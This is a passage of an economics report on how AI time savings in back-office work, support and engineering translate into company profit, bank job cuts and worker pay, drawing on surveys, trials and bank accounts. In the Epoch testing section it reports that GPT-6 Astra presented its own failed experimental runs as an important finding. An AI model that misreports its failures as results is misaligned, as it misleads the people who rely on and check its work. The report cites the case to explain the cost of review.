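where s is the share of the department's hours that goes into the task, u is the fraction of that work on which staff use AI, and g is the fraction of the time that AI saves there. The time spent on checking the output and on rework is c and r, both as fractions of the old time. The last term, k, is the fraction of the freed time that the company turns into fewer paid hours.

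A hypothetical compliance team of twenty analysts works 800 hours a week and spends half of that time gathering information on alerts and writing notes. AI can handle 80% of this work, and people still handle the exceptions that make up the rest. On that 80%, AI cuts the time needed by 60%, but checking its output adds back 15% of the original time and correcting mistakes adds another 5%, leaving a net saving of 40%. The team frees 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16% of its hours, which is 128 hours a week, or 6.4 hours per analyst.

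That equals 3.2 jobs, but no analyst has become unnecessary, because each has only a little more than an hour free per day, in pieces of a few minutes. The manager may be able to combine this time and leave two posts unfilled when people quit, which would save 80 paid hours. The 60% saving on the task would then be a 10% saving for the department, before the AI supplier's fee.

Checking can grow until it limits how much other work gets done. At the software company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, but part of the measured gain still came with less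 human checking. A bank could not so easily shift reviews of suspicious payments from people to AI.

The way teams are staffed also keeps saved time from reducing paid hours. Taobao's agents handled 2.7 chats at once on average, so ending one chat five seconds earlier doesn't free five seconds of an agent's day. A support centre needs enough staff for its busiest hour, and an accounts department needs enough for the end of the month, even if the rest of the time is quiet.

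Saved time can be useful even if it doesn't lower the wage bill. The analysts could use it to investigate more alerts, answer customers sooner or have a less hurried day. If they have a less hurried day, the workers themselves receive the gain. In engineering, the same staff usually produce more software, which raises profit only if the extra software is worth something to the company or its customers.

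### When nobody needs to check

AI would save much more time if its output became good enough to use unchecked. If AI handled the same 80% of the alert work without human review, the invented team would free 320 hours a week instead of 128, enough for eight full jobs. Savings could therefore stay small for years and then rise quickly as one task after another stops needing review.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six AI models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in that round, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

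*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a score of 65% as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Such a score therefore does not mean that AI saves 65% of the work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer would have to understand the experiment to notice the error, so checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

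Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Matching invoices and clearing false sanctions matches are more clearly defined than designing a research project, so people may be able to use AI's back-office work without checking it sooner than they can for Epoch's tasks, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

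The table lists the main measurements by function. The compliance and operations rows contain the nearest available evidence, since neither study measured alerts, identity checks, reconciliation, claims or invoices.

| Function | Measured result | Design | Date | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 14–15% more issues resolved per hour | Staggered introduction, 5,179 agents | First published 2023 | Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond |
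| Customer support | Chats 1.1% shorter | Randomised trial, 5,940 newer agents | January–February 2024 | Ni and colleagues |
| Online sales | Similar sales rate to staff, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation | Company's study of its own product, 20 websites | 2026 | Tannenbaum |
| Compliance (nearest: legal tasks) | Productivity up 50–130% in five of six tasks | Randomised trial, 137 law students | Published April 2026 | Schwarcz and colleagues |
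| Operations (nearest: general office work) | 31% less time on email, meetings unchanged | Randomised trial, 7,137 workers at 66 companies | Published 2025 | Dillon and colleagues |
| Engineering | 26% more tasks completed | Three randomised trials, 4,867 developers | Published 2024 | Cui and colleagues |
| Engineering | Tasks took 19% longer | Randomised trial, 16 developers, 246 tasks | Early 2025 | METR |
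| Engineering | 46% more pull requests | Staggered adoption, 802 developers at one company | January 2024–April 2026 | He and colleagues |
| Engineering, stronger against weaker model | 1.4 points more pull requests merged, not significant | Natural experiment, 297 developers | May–July 2026 | Hua |

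## Do the savings reach company revenue and profit?

So far, the time that AI saves has rarely changed a company's revenue or staff numbers by much. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the companies used AI, more than 90% of the executives reported that it had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. On average, the executives estimated that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% in total over those three years.

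That average is rough, because executives picked one of five answers and the researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. Executives in these panels have forecast their own sales and employment well in the past. But nobody can check these answers in the same way, because company accounts don't show how much of total sales AI caused.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 US executives, mostly chief financial officers, near the end of 2025 and found a somewhat larger effect. The executives estimated how much AI had changed their companies' revenue and employment, and the researchers subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. By this measure, AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, and by about 0.8% in finance. For 2026, the executives expected an average gain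 of 1.8%, and more than 2% in finance and high-skill services.

Most companies were spending too little on AI to expect much more. The median company with at least 500 workers planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median smaller company planned to spend $357. The software company that He and colleagues studied was spending at a rate of about $10,000 a year per developer.

The executives expected AI to reduce US employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs, with roughly three quarters of the losses in finance and high-skill services. Half of the companies said AI would replace no roles. Where executives did name roles, they described AI as replacing office and administrative support work twice as often as enhancing it. The two answers were closer to balanced for accountants, analysts and similar staff, and "enhance" was about three times as common as "replace"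 for sales staff. By 2028 the executives expected routine clerical workers' share of all staff to fall by more than two percentage points. Total employment can therefore look almost stable while companies cut bookkeepers and data-entry clerks.

Most of the revenue gain, however, came from sources other than replacing clerks. Baslandze and colleagues asked companies that invest in AI why they do it. Companies that gave high importance to new or better products reported gains in revenue per employee about one percentage point larger than other companies investing in AI, and so did companies that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Companies that wanted to reduce labour costs had no clearly larger gain, although cost-cutting mattered somewhat more among large companies.

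These are correlations, and revenue per employee is a poor measure of cost-cutting. A company that spends less on outsourced bookkeeping earns more profit without a change in its revenue or headcount. Revenue per employee also rises when a company merely wins customers from its rivals.

### Output up 3%, labour cost per worker flat

Baslandze and colleagues also asked about output and costs directly. The table gives the average answers from companies with at least 500 workers.

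| Change attributed to AI, large companies | 2025, reported | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +2.10% | +3.06% |
| Revenue | +1.04% | +1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.70% |
| Labour cost per worker | −0.03% | −0.28% |
| Operating costs other than labour | +0.03% | −0.32% |

According to the figures, finance executives did not expect AI to raise what their companies pay per worker within the year. This does not establish that workers will produce 3% more and receive none of the gain.

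The executives were estimating only the part of the change in pay that AI causes, so their answers don't show that pay will stand still. A company could raise everyone's pay by 4% because of inflation and competition for staff and still answer "no change". If AI raises wages across the labour market, as it can in the task model, an individual employer would probably see a higher going rate and not connect it to AI.

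Labour cost per worker also depends on whom a company employs. It rises when a company replaces clerks with higher-paid engineers, even if nobody gets a raise, and falls when a highly paid manager leaves and the company doesn't fill the post. The average of −0.28% is also much smaller than the changes the executives could choose from. Baslandze and colleagues counted "little to no change" as zero and a change of 1–5% as 3%, so the average would be about −0.28% if, in every hundred companies, nine more expected a 1–5% fall than expected a 1–5% rise.

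The two figures also leave out prices, AI fees and other costs, which are needed to calculate the owners' share. The rest of the table provides some of this information. A hypothetical company might have revenue of $100m, a payroll of $30m, other operating costs of $55m and profit before interest, tax and depreciation of $15m. If every expectation for 2026 came true, its revenue would be $101.8m, its payroll $29.7m and its other costs $54.8m. Profit would rise by $2.3m and payroll would fall by $0.3m, so the owners would get all of the $2m combined gain plus the $0.3m cut from payroll.

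That result depends on the company selling more while buying less, which is optimistic. If other costs grew in line with revenue, profit would rise by only $1.1m. Even then, the owners would gain and the payroll would shrink.

Executives' expectations about AI have also been a poor guide to what happens. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), reports that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's annual survey in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% said that it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered in both years. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

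The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. Those in Britain expected about two thirds of the cut to come from hiring fewer people rather than losing existing staff. Reduced hiring would be hard to see from inside a company because nobody is dismissed.

### Does AI make companies productive, or do productive companies buy AI?

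Researchers can avoid relying on executives' opinions by comparing the accounts of companies that use AI with those of companies that don't. But the two groups were different to begin with. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying British companies were more likely to use AI. In a plain comparison, advantages that these companies already had would look like effects of AI.

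Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, tried to solve this problem for Europe. They combined company accounts with an annual survey of about 12,000 companies in the European Union and 800 in the United States, none in finance. They matched each EU company with US companies of the same size and sector that had similar innovation, investment, management practices and use of outside finance. They then used the share of those US companies that had adopted AI to predict whether the EU company would.

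The US share serves as an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether a company adopts AI but has no other connection with its productivity. An EU company's own success can't cause its US peers to buy AI, so the method should remove the reverse effect, in which success leads to adoption. In its simplest form the calculation is

effect of adopting AI = difference in productivity ÷ difference in AI use

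with both differences taken between EU companies whose US peers use a lot of AI and EU companies whose US peers use little. Suppose that 35% of EU companies with keen US peers use AI, compared with 25% of the others, and that the companies with keen peers are on average 0.4% more productive. If the ten-point difference in AI use is the only reason, then adopting AI raises a company's productivity by 0.4 ÷ 0.10, or 4%.

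These inputs are invented, but Aldasoro and colleagues do estimate a one-time 4% increase in output per worker, with no job losses in the short run. Medium and large companies gained most.

Some of the 4% may come from good management or heavy investment rather than AI. Aldasoro and colleagues adjust for country, sector, year and the companies' finances, but the traits on which they matched companies include good management and heavy investment, which raise productivity with or without AI. If a group of US companies uses a lot of AI because it is well managed, its European counterparts are probably well managed too. A euro-area study summarised in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in productivity between AI users and non-users overall.

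Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain in Europe to capital deepening, whereas Baslandze and colleagues find that capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the gain at US companies, which mostly rent AI by subscription. The findings may differ because the European survey also counts big data analytics as AI, and a large analytics system usually requires a company to buy its own software and equipment. The source of the gain matters to owners because, as in the task model, the cost of added equipment can use up most of the extra output.

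Aldasoro and colleagues report that workers at companies with AI earn higher wages, which would be the best news for workers in any of these studies. Their summary gives a figure for productivity but not for wages, and heise online's *Economically significant* reports higher wages only "in some cases". Without a wage figure, readers cannot calculate how much of the productivity gain went to workers. Productivity rose by 4%, so pay would have had to rise by as much to keep pace, and a 1% rise would have left most of the gain to others.

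The wage result is also safer to treat as a difference between companies than as an effect of AI, because companies that pay well adopt AI more often, and average pay rises when a company hires more specialists.

### Profit

Of the 1,719 respondents to McKinsey's survey in May and June 2026, 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit (revenue minus running costs and depreciation, before interest and tax). The share was about the same in 2025, although the proportion of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots to wider use has since risen from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% of respondents credited AI with 5% or more of operating profit and also described its value as significant.

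The 37% includes companies where AI added almost nothing, and it is based on respondents' own estimates, collected by a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Among respondents whose companies used AI in service operations, 38% reported lower costs there, usually by 10% or less. A saving of that size in one department can easily be too small to notice in the whole company's profit.

Two newer studies measure profit using company accounts. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, linked a Bank of Italy survey from the third quarter of 2024 to the accounts and payroll records of Italian companies with at least 50 employees. About 11% of the companies already used AI. They compared the change in results at companies that used AI with the change at those that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any advantage that stayed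 constant over time. They found that AI raised labour productivity and profitability.

Total employment did not detectably change at the Italian companies, but they employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers, so their higher profit did not come from cutting office staff overall. The survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so a company with a new warehouse robot may have counted as an adopter. The companies that used AI also expected to raise their prices by less than others did, which suggests that customers may receive part of the gain.

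*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) covers 13,331 listed companies worldwide from 2010 to 2025. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search earnings calls, the quarterly conversations between managers and investors, for statements that a company was actually using or investing in AI. They counted a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never became adopters.

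Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, revenue and revenue per employee grew roughly 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at their matches, with no clear difference in employment growth. Afterwards, the gap in revenue growth closed, and employment grew about 0.7 points a year more slowly at adopters. Their profit margin before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation was 2.2 percentage points higher.

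On revenue of $100m, 2.2 points would be an extra $2.2m a year, a large gain for owners. But the estimate is weak. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to +4.5 points. The margins of adopters and their matches had begun to diverge before adoption, which casts doubt on the assumption that they would otherwise have moved together. This measure of profit also leaves out the cost of any servers and software the companies bought. The evidence for slower employment growth is stronger, because that result is statistically significant and the two groups' employment was not clearly diverging before adoption.

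Rice and Guerrini observe only what managers tell investors about AI use, not the use itself. Managers who already plan to cut staff may have more reason to talk about AI. In that case, the restructuring rather than the technology would explain both the slower hiring and the better margin.

### Why people notice gains that the accounts do not contain

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, more than twice the share who saw any effect on profit. Similarly, the finance executives at large companies thought AI had raised output per worker by 2.1% in 2025, but their answers on revenue and employment imply about half that. Those at smaller companies thought the gain was 1.7%, but their answers imply about 0.6%.

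Baslandze and colleagues think delay is the likely reason, citing the productivity J-curve that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A company that adopts a major new technology has to clean up its data, redesign its procedures and train its staff. This work has lasting value, but accountants mostly record it as an ordinary cost, and it produces nothing to sell. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, like the letter J.

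For example, suppose a company with 100 employees and revenue of $20m assigns five of them for a year to rebuild its order processing around AI. If the other 95 each sell as much as before, revenue falls to $19m and measured productivity drops by 5%, even though no one has become less productive. A researcher who looks only at that year will underestimate AI's effect. If the system later raises revenue to $21.6m with the same staff, productivity will be 8% higher than before the project, but a researcher who measures from the low point will find a gain of almost 14%.

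The evidence that companies are on such a curve is suggestive at best. Baslandze and colleagues point out that the gains executives perceived in 2025 closely match the gains they expected in revenue and employment in 2026. But the same executives gave both answers at the same time, so the match shows only that they believe there is a delay. The dip and recovery that Rice and Guerrini found come from actual company accounts. However, many of the companies behind the later figures adopted AI only after 2022, when the technology was much better, so the recovery may not be the result of earlier investment.

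Other explanations give no reason to expect profit to rise later. People may misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's trial did, or save time in pieces too small to reduce paid hours. Running costs can also offset part of the saving. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of these costs.

The gain may also have gone to customers. If an outsourced bookkeeping firm processes 10% more invoices with the same staff, but competition forces it to cut its price per invoice by 9%, its revenue per employee barely changes. The firm earns no more even though its clerks get more done, and the gain will not appear in its accounts later.

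## What have companies that cut support jobs done with the money?

Banks publish their staff costs, profits and payments to shareholders, so their accounts are among the best places to see where money goes after a job cut. On 22 October 2026, Barclays announced that it was cutting about 5,000 jobs that year, or 5% of its workforce. About 60% of the cuts fall on support functions such as developers, and 1,000 roles had already gone, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). The same day, the bank announced a quarterly pre-tax profit of £2.3bn, up 12%, and a £500m share buyback, according to Ingham's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (2026). In a buyback, a company pays shareholders for some of their shares, so future profit is divided among fewer shares.

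The savings from dismissing developers could pay for later buybacks, but hardly for this one. Four fifths of the jobs still existed, and Barclays had spent £201m in that quarter alone on "structural cost actions", its term for the up-front cost of such changes. Barclays' stated purpose was to lower costs permanently and so "generate capacity for investment" (The News International, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking*, 2026).

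Barclays also said it expected £1.1bn of gross efficiency savings in 2027, according to *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026). Average pay and benefits at the bank are about £100,000, so cutting 5,000 jobs can explain only roughly £0.5bn of that. The bank's chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that it would be a mistake to attribute all 5,000 cuts to AI, and the union Unite accused Barclays of using the technology as an excuse.

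### Where Barclays' extra income went

Barclays' *2025 Results Announcement* (2026) reports £0.7bn of gross savings for 2025, counted before the company spent any of the money on something else. Operating costs still rose by £0.8bn because of inflation, new investment, business growth and the cost of absorbing Tesco Bank, which Barclays had bought. Without the savings, costs would have risen by about £1.5bn. Some of the £0.7bn therefore helped pay for raises and new projects before any of it could reach shareholders.

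The bank's accounts show how it divided its total income each year, so comparing two years shows how it divided the increase, although not which expenses the savings paid for.

| Barclays, £m | 2024 | 2025 | Share of the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 4,994 | 5,099 | 4.5% |
| Bonuses | 1,865 | 2,082 | 9.2% |
| Pensions, social security and other pay | 1,899 | 2,072 | 7.4% |
| Outsourcing, redundancy and other staffing | 1,118 | 1,354 | 10.0% |
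| Other costs (net) | 6,822 | 7,115 | 12.5% |
| Loan losses | 1,982 | 2,279 | 12.6% |
| Profit before tax | 8,108 | 9,139 | 43.8% |
| Total income | 26,788 | 29,140 | 100% |

Employees received £495m more in pay and benefits than in 2024, which was 21% of the additional income. Their share of total income fell from 32.7% to 31.8%. Profit made up 44% of the additional income, compared with 30% of all income in 2024.

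The gains to employees were also uneven. The bonus charge rose by £217m and salaries by £105m, although salaries are a much larger expense. Barclays raised the pool of new bonus awards by 15%, to £2.21bn. It offered UK staff represented by Unite a raise of 3.2% overall and 4% for junior employees, according to People Matters. These accounts combine pay for all staff, so larger bonuses for traders can raise the total while support staff lose.

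Barclays' outsourcing costs rose by 34%, to £929m, and could include work that its own employees used to do. If so, a falling headcount would overstate how much labour the bank had saved. Barclays also excluded £834m of pay from its 2025 staff costs because the money went into building software, which accountants treat as an investment. Part of the saving from dismissing developers can therefore appear in a bank's accounts only in later years, as a smaller charge for writing off software.

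Total profit understates how well shareholders did. Dividends and buybacks announced for 2025 came to £3.7bn, up 23% from 2024, and buybacks alone rose from £1.75bn to £2.5bn. Profit belonging to ordinary shareholders grew by 16%, but earnings per share grew by 22% because buybacks had reduced the number of shares.

### Interest rates, trading and earlier cuts

Higher interest rates could account for the whole rise in Barclays' 2025 profit. Banks hold deposits on which they pay little interest, and Barclays uses long-term contracts called interest-rate swaps to earn a fixed return on part of this money. As contracts from the years of low rates expire, the bank replaces them at today's higher rates. Gross income from this "structural hedge" rose by £1.2bn in 2025, more than the £1.0bn rise in pre-tax profit.

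Someone else could attribute two thirds of the profit increase to the £0.7bn of cost savings. Both calculations use correct figures, but together they explain more than the whole increase because other costs also rose. To find the effect of AI, a researcher would need to know what Barclays would have earned without it, which the accounts can't show.

The quarter in which Barclays announced the 5,000 cuts presents the same difficulty. Income from equities trading rose by about £320m (47%) to £1bn, while income from trading bonds, currencies and commodities fell by about £240m (19%), also to £1bn. The bank's profit rose by about £250m. Its UK retail business earned a margin of 3.69 percentage points between loans and deposits, up from 2.49 points five years earlier.

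The effects of earlier restructuring are just as hard to separate from those of AI. Barclays reported a combined £1.7bn of efficiency savings in 2024 and 2025. It spent £235m on redundancy and restructuring in 2024 and £199m in 2025. Some of the profit in those years came from cuts the bank might have made without AI.

Large US banks earn so much that job cuts barely affect their profits. Six of them, including JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo, together shed about 15,000 employees while earning $47bn in the first quarter of 2026, 18% more than a year earlier, according to *AI’s impact on operations has been brutally efficient* (Toulon, 2026). If each job had cost $200,000 a year and all 15,000 people had been gone for the whole quarter, the banks would have saved $0.75bn before severance pay, roughly a tenth of the $7bn or so by which their profit rose. Large US banks then cut more than 10,000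 further jobs around the second quarter, the biggest proportional reduction in at least six years, according to *Se registra mayor recorte de personal bancario en años* (Gestión, 2026). Heavy stock-market activity had made that quarter exceptional too.

In May 2025 Marianne Lake, then head of JPMorgan's consumer bank, said she expected the number of operations staff to fall by about 10% over five years, a forecast she called conservative. That decline is only about 2% a year, which a bank could probably achieve by not replacing people who leave. No single announcement would then mark when money moved from payroll to other uses.

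### What the banks plan to do with future savings

Targets are weaker evidence than accounts, since banks can miss or change them, but they show how managers aim to divide income between costs and profit. Barclays aims to increase income by more than 5% a year from 2025 to 2028 and to reduce costs from 61% of income to the low 50s. If income grows by exactly 5% a year and costs reach 53% of income, income will be £33.7bn in 2028 and costs will be £17.9bn, up from £17.7bn in 2025. Nearly all of the £4.6bn of added income would then be profit before loan losses and tax.

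Barclays plans to pay shareholders more than £15bn over those three years. It has also promised more investment, and some of the savings may let it offer more competitive loan or deposit rates. But with total costs hardly growing, it would be difficult for the bank to let its pay bill grow as fast as its income.

Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that works mainly in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, announced a similar plan in May 2026. It would cut more than 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030, according to Li (2026), *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030*. The bank had about 51,000 people in support services, its equivalent of back-office jobs. It was already expanding its use of AI in this work. A partnership signed in July 2025 brings AI from the Chinese company Alibaba into client service, sales intelligence, risk management and compliance,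 according to the bank's *Financial review*.

The bank's results before the announcement look much like Barclays'. Standard Chartered's figures in the table come from Standard Chartered (2026), AJ Bell's *Standard Chartered announces buyback but profit shy of consensus* and City AM's *Standard Chartered hikes investor returns despite profit miss*.

| | Barclays 2024 | Barclays 2025 | Standard Chartered 2024 | Standard Chartered 2025 |
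|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £26.8bn | £29.1bn | $19.5bn | $20.9bn |
| Operating expenses | £16.7bn | £17.7bn | about $11.8bn | $12.3bn |
| Profit before tax | £8.1bn | £9.1bn | $6.0bn | $7.0bn |
| Earnings per share | 36.0p | 43.8p | 141 cents | 195 cents |
| Dividend per share | 8.4p | 8.6p | 37 cents | 61 cents |
| Return on tangible equity | 10.5% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 11.9% |

Standard Chartered wants its return on tangible equity to exceed 15% in 2028 and reach about 18% in 2030, according to AJ Bell's *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage*. This measure is profit for shareholders as a percentage of their equity in the bank, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill. Before setting these targets, the bank had announced $9.1bn of dividends and buybacks in the two years after its 2023 results, so here too large payouts came before the new job cuts.

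Standard Chartered also aims to raise income per employee by about 20% by 2028, with total income growing by 5–7% a year and earnings per share by a high-teens percentage, according to London South East. The bank could meet the income-per-employee target with almost the same number of people, because three years of growth at 5–7% would raise total income by 16–23%.

The earnings target is harder to reconcile with a constant split of income between owners and staff. Growth of 17% a year raises earnings per share by 60% in three years. If buybacks reduce the number of shares by 10% and the tax rate stays the same, pre-tax profit must rise from $7.0bn to about $10.0bn. If income also grows by 6% a year, all costs and loan losses together can grow by only about 2% a year. Average pay could still rise faster than that if the bank employed fewer people or spent less on other things, but the total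 paid to employees would probably grow more slowly than income.

### The same headcount after 25,000 automated roles

Bill Winters, Standard Chartered's chief executive, denied that the plan was about cutting costs. He said the bank was replacing "in some cases, lower-value human capital" with financial and investment capital, and later apologised for the quoted phrase, as Norman (2026) recounts in *From mild to wild*. In the task model, companies replace labour with capital when capital is cheaper, so his explanation doesn't rule out cost-cutting.

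Winters told a conference in Hong Kong on 3 November 2026 that Standard Chartered had about 100,000 employees, the same as when he joined 11 years earlier, although it had automated some 25,000 roles and replaced them with others (*AI抢饭碗？*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026).

If his figures are right, the bank automated about 2,300 roles a year. Cutting 15% of 51,000 support roles between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 would eliminate fewer, about 1,700 a year. The history is therefore a good reason not to treat the announced cuts as a forecast of total job losses. It also fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect, the demand for labour that new tasks create.

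But we can't tell from a stable headcount who received the gain. The bank has been hiring relationship managers for wealthy clients, and a payments clerk in Chennai, one of the support centres that 凤凰网 expects the cuts to hit hardest, is unlikely to become one. The new roles may pay more or less than the old ones, and different people may hold them. Profit can also grow much faster than pay while headcount stays the same. And the past 11 years may be a poor guide if AI can now do some of the new tasks as well.

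### Savings shared through pay

Barclays has given ordinary staff a small stake in the company. In the *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Venkatakrishnan announced a grant of about £500 in shares to nearly all full-time employees below managing director, the second such grant in two years. For 90,000 people this would cost £45m, or 1.2% of the £3.7bn announced for shareholders that year. Barclays has also promised to spend £150m on employees' skills by 2030. Both amounts benefit staff, but they are small compared with the cost savings or the shareholder payouts.

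Klarna, a Swedish payments company, says it has shared its savings from AI with its staff through higher pay. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, it reported that its workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mostly because it didn't replace people who left. Average pay had risen 61%, from $126,000 to $203,000, and revenue per employee had more than tripled, to about $1.1m.

Multiplying headcount by average pay gives a payroll of about $696m before and $590m after, a fall of roughly 15% despite the large increase for those who stayed. The remaining employees could have received a generous part of the gain, as in the "10% raise" column of the invented clerks' company, while employees as a group received less. Average pay also rose far more slowly than revenue per employee. Klarna still made a net loss that quarter, so owners didn't necessarily collect the difference as profit.

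The 61% may not be a raise in the usual sense either, because average pay also rises when lower-paid people leave. If five employees earn $80,000 and five earn $170,000, the average rises from $125,000 to $170,000 when the first five leave. To separate the two effects, Klarna would have to publish the pay of the same employees in both years.

Some of Klarna's early savings came from worse service. In 2024 the company said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. When savings come from worse service, the productivity gain is smaller than the savings, because customers get less for their money.

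### Share prices on the day of the announcement

Shareholders can gain from a job cut long before it saves any money, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect in later years. If investors believe a cut will raise after-tax profit by $100m every year, and they want a 10% return, the company's value rises by about $1bn on the day of the announcement. A tally of dividends and buybacks would not include this gain at first.

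Standard Chartered's shares rose 2.5% in Hong Kong on the day it announced its cuts, according to 凤凰网. But the bank raised its profitability targets in the same presentation, so investors may have been responding to its plans for wealth management. Bank shares also move this much on ordinary news. Barclays' shares rose 3.6% after its results in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). They fell 3.0% after its results for the first quarter of 2026, although profit was higher and the bank was buying back another £500m of shares, according to Alliance News' *Barclays announces GBP500 million buyback amid "solid" first quarter* (2026).

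Economists deal with this by studying many announcements and subtracting each share's usual response to the market's movement that day. If a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but rises 2.5% on the day of the announcement with the same market rise, the unexplained part is 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over hundreds of companies removes most of the effect of unrelated news, but not the effect of news that companies routinely announce alongside job cuts.

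The best-known evidence of this kind predates modern AI. In *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (2009), Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock examined 4,273 job-loss announcements by large US companies between 1970 and 1999. Share prices tended to fall, but the reaction became less negative over the three decades. They suggest that cuts meant to improve efficiency had become more common relative to cuts forced by weak demand, which investors take as a sign of falling sales.

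A company has a reason to attribute job cuts to AI even when weak demand is the real cause, because investors tend to prefer the efficiency explanation. If they believe it, the share price may rise, then fall later when the savings don't appear. A one-day rise reflects what investors expect owners to receive. Investors can be wrong about how much the company will save and how much of the saving competitors will force it to pass on to customers.

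## Are workers who produce more with AI paid more?

Records that follow individual workers, unlike company accounts, can show whether a clerk who gets more done with AI earns more for it. Well before AI, economists used such records to study rent-sharing, in which a company passes part of its extra income on to its workers.

*Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies that link data on workers to data on their employers. In these studies, pay is typically 0.5–1.5% higher when value added per worker (revenue minus payments to suppliers, divided by the number of staff) is 10% higher. At a company with value added of $100,000 per worker and average pay of $60,000, a 10% increase would add $10,000 per worker, of which the worker would get $300–900.

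A company's results can change for reasons that have little to do with its productivity. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) reduces this problem by using US tax records to compare companies whose first patent application the patent office initially allowed with those whose first application it initially rejected. Within the same technical field and year, the two groups had developed alike before the decision. A patent in the most valuable fifth raised the sum of pay and gross profit by about $12,400 per employee a year, and average pay by $3,700. Workers therefore received about 30 cents of each extra dollar, though this was divided very unevenly among them.

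| Employees | Rise in annual pay after a valuable patent |
|---|---|
| All | $3,700 |
| Already employed when the company applied, and stayed | $7,800 |
| New hires | None detectable |
| Men | $5,900 |
| Women | None detectable |
| Inventors | $16,900 |
| Non-inventors | $2,200 |
| Best-paid quarter of each company | $8,100 |
| Other three quarters | None detectable |

Kline and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cost of replacing employees. At these companies, replacing an experienced employee costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, so the company saves money by giving that employee a raise to stay.

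Back-office staff who use AI may have less of this protection. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of support agents, the AI assistant helped novices most, which makes experienced agents easier to replace. A patent also stops rivals from copying a product, but rivals can all buy the same AI. Back-office workers will therefore probably get less than thirty cents from AI.

### Danish workers who use AI

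The most direct test of whether AI users get raises comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks, accountants, customer-support specialists and software developers, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 people answered each time, and Humlum and Vestergaard linked their answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

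Chatbot users earned more than non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, but the gap was about as large before ChatGPT existed, so it isn't evidence that chatbots raised their pay. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users, and other users earned about 4% more.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes in pay, using difference-in-differences as Ropele and Tagliabracci did for company results. If users earned 9% more than non-users before ChatGPT and both groups then got 6% raises, users would still earn 9% more, but the estimated effect would be zero. The actual estimates were close to zero. They rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. The month-by-month estimates are less precise and rule out effects larger than 3%.

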